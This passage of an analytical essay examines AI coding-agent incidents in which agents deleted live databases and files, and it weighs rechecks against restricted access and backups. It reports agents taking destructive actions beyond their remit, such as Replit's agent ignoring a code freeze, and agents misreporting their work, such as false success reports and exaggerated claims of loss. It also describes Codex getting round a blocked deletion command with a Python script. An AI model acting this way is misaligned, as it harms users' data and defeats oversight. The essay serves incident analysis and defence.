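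| Prisma's example | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Wrong setting, possibly stale |
| Yue's mailbox | Yes | No | No | Not applicable | Lost instruction |
| DataTalks.Club, Grigorev's belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stale belief |
| DataTalks.Club, Claude's belief | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Probably | Possibly stale |

Only one of the six incidents clearly involved a stale belief, which we know the user held. Some kind of check would probably have prevented at least two of the incidents, those involving Gemini CLI and DataTalks.Club, and perhaps others.

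These numbers are weak evidence about agents in general. Even if the six cases were a random sample, one in six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. They are also far from random, since people tend to publish accounts of dramatic losses.

Counting entries in a public database wouldn't fully solve this. The AI Incident Database, for example, groups an incident with an earlier one if both have the same causes, harms and AI system, so a fault that affects many users of one tool may appear as a single incident. Its entry for Gemini CLI, *Incident 1178*, describes the loss in three sentences. That is enough to see that the agent mistook a failed command for a successful one, but an equally short summary of the DataTalks.Club case could easily leave out the unpacked archive.

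### What the agents said afterwards

Several of these accounts rely partly on the agent's explanation of its own behaviour, which may be unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". But the agent also said it had destroyed months of work, when the project was nine days old. It claimed to have destroyed every version of the database too, but the rollback worked.

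Gemini made a similar mistake. It told Gupta that its commands had sent the files to "an unknown location", according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. Gupta concluded that the commands had overwritten nearly all of them. Both agents got verifiable facts wrong, which is a reason to doubt their unverifiable claims about motives.

The PocketOS agent's explanation fits the sequence of events better, but the agent wrote it after Crane asked why it had deleted the database. By then, anyone could have inferred that the agent had wrongly expected the deletion to stay within staging. A note written before the command, such as "this volume belongs to staging only", would be much stronger evidence that the agent believed this when it acted.

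A transcript records what an agent observed and which commands it ran, so it can often help answer the first three questions, but the fourth is about something that didn't happen. A developer who kept the transcript could test it by restarting the agent many times from just before the action, in a copy of the system, with the result of a fresh check added to its context. A missing check would be a good explanation for the incident if the agent stopped in 49 of 50 runs, but not if it still deleted the database in 40 of them after seeing that it was live.

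### Why published cases may understate stale beliefs

Many errors from stale beliefs are probably too small to attract attention. An agent might book a meeting in a room that someone else has just taken, or send a parcel to a customer's old address. The person affected may correct the mistake without learning what caused it.

Suppose half of all database wipes become public, but only one in a hundred wrong bookings does. If the public record contained five wipes and one wrong booking, there would have been about ten wipes and a hundred wrong bookings. These rates are invented, but they show how a common fault could look rare.

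Some errors leave no visible sign. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of the coding tool Antigravity reports that accepting the agent's changes sometimes wrote nothing to disk, yet the agent reported success and supplied test results for code that didn't exist. The report is unverified, and the agent's belief that the changes had been saved would have been false from the start. But a stale belief can also produce a normal-looking success message, as when an agent updates a spreadsheet that the team stopped using that morning.

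Investigators may also mistake stale beliefs for other faults. A reader who saw only Fortune's summary of the DataTalks.Club case would probably call it a setup mistake. To recognize the stale belief, the reader needs to know the order of events, including when Claude unpacked the archive. Other short reports may leave out similar details.

Incidents from solo projects may also be a poor guide to agents in large organisations. Gupta was experimenting with his own files, and Grigorev ran his infrastructure alone. Outside changes are rarer when nobody else is working on the system. An agent that shares a company's calendar, storage and customer records with hundreds of people and other agents has many more chances to act on outdated information. Most of the office tasks that Lilienthal and Hong examined included a read that a later step relied on, so other people's changes in between could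 affect them.

Given these arguments, published cases probably understate the number of stale beliefs, but we can't tell by how much. Beliefs that were never true can also cause small, silent errors, so better records might raise the counts of both kinds.

### Why access and backups may matter more

Restricting access can prevent a deletion whichever kind of mistake the agent makes. If Replit's agent had been unable to change the live database, it couldn't have deleted the data, whether it misread an empty result, mistook the database for a test copy or ignored the freeze. A recheck helps with only some of these mistakes, and only if the agent acts on what it finds.

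The next table compares three measures. "Restricted access" means the agent has only the permissions its task requires, and "independent backup" means a recent copy that the agent's actions can't delete.

| Incident | Fresh look before acting | Restricted access | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Probably prevents it | Doesn't help, since the task was to move these files | Limits the loss |
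| Replit | Doubtful | Prevents it | Limits the loss |
| PocketOS | Might prevent it | Prevents it | Limits the loss |
| Prisma's example | Might prevent it | Prevents it | Limits the loss |
| Yue's mailbox | Doesn't help | Prevents it, since suggesting deletions needs only read access | Limits the loss |
| DataTalks.Club | Prevents it | Prevents it if the live system is out of reach | Limits the loss |

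The repairs made after these incidents also do not depend on the agent deciding to recheck. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Railway added a delay before permanent deletion. Grigorev put the new website in a separate Terraform project, turned on settings that block deletion of the database, and began exporting a nightly backup to storage outside Terraform's control.

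Grigorev's deletion settings are simple guards, because Terraform and AWS will not delete the database while the settings are on. He also describes a weaker protection he read about online. Someone had blocked a particular deletion command, so the coding agent Codex deleted the files with a short Python script instead. The block covered only one way of writing the command, whereas a guard in the receiving system applies however the request arrives.

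Backups also reduce the value of checking. In the earlier example of a £5,000 loss, an accurate check was worth about £100. If an independent backup reduces the loss to £100 of downtime, the same check is worth about £2. The check may still be worthwhile, but skipping it matters far less. Backups help much less with a refund or an email, which restoring a database can't undo.

Restricting access may not prevent every wrong deletion, because an agent whose job is to delete unused volumes must have permission to delete volumes. The provider can limit this permission to test volumes or require a second person's approval, but an allowed deletion may still be wrong if the volume has come into use.

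The incidents roughly divide by whether the agent's task required the kind of action that caused the damage. The agents at Replit and PocketOS had no reason to delete live data, and Yue's agent only had to suggest deletions, so tighter permissions would have stopped all three. Gemini had to move files and Claude had to remove resources, and checking the current state first would probably have prevented both losses. Better permissions could therefore prevent many of the dramatic failures, and stale and unchecked beliefs would then account for a larger share of the rest.

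People also make assumptions about permissions and backups. Crane thought his token could only manage domains, Grigorev thought his backups would outlive the database, and Lemkin thought his preview and live databases were separate. All three were wrong from the start, and each could have found out before the agent did any damage. A company can check such assumptions by trying to delete a disposable volume with a token that should not allow it, or by restoring a backup to a spare server. Grigorev now has a script that turns his exported backups into a working database on his own computer, so each use also tests whether the backup can be restored.
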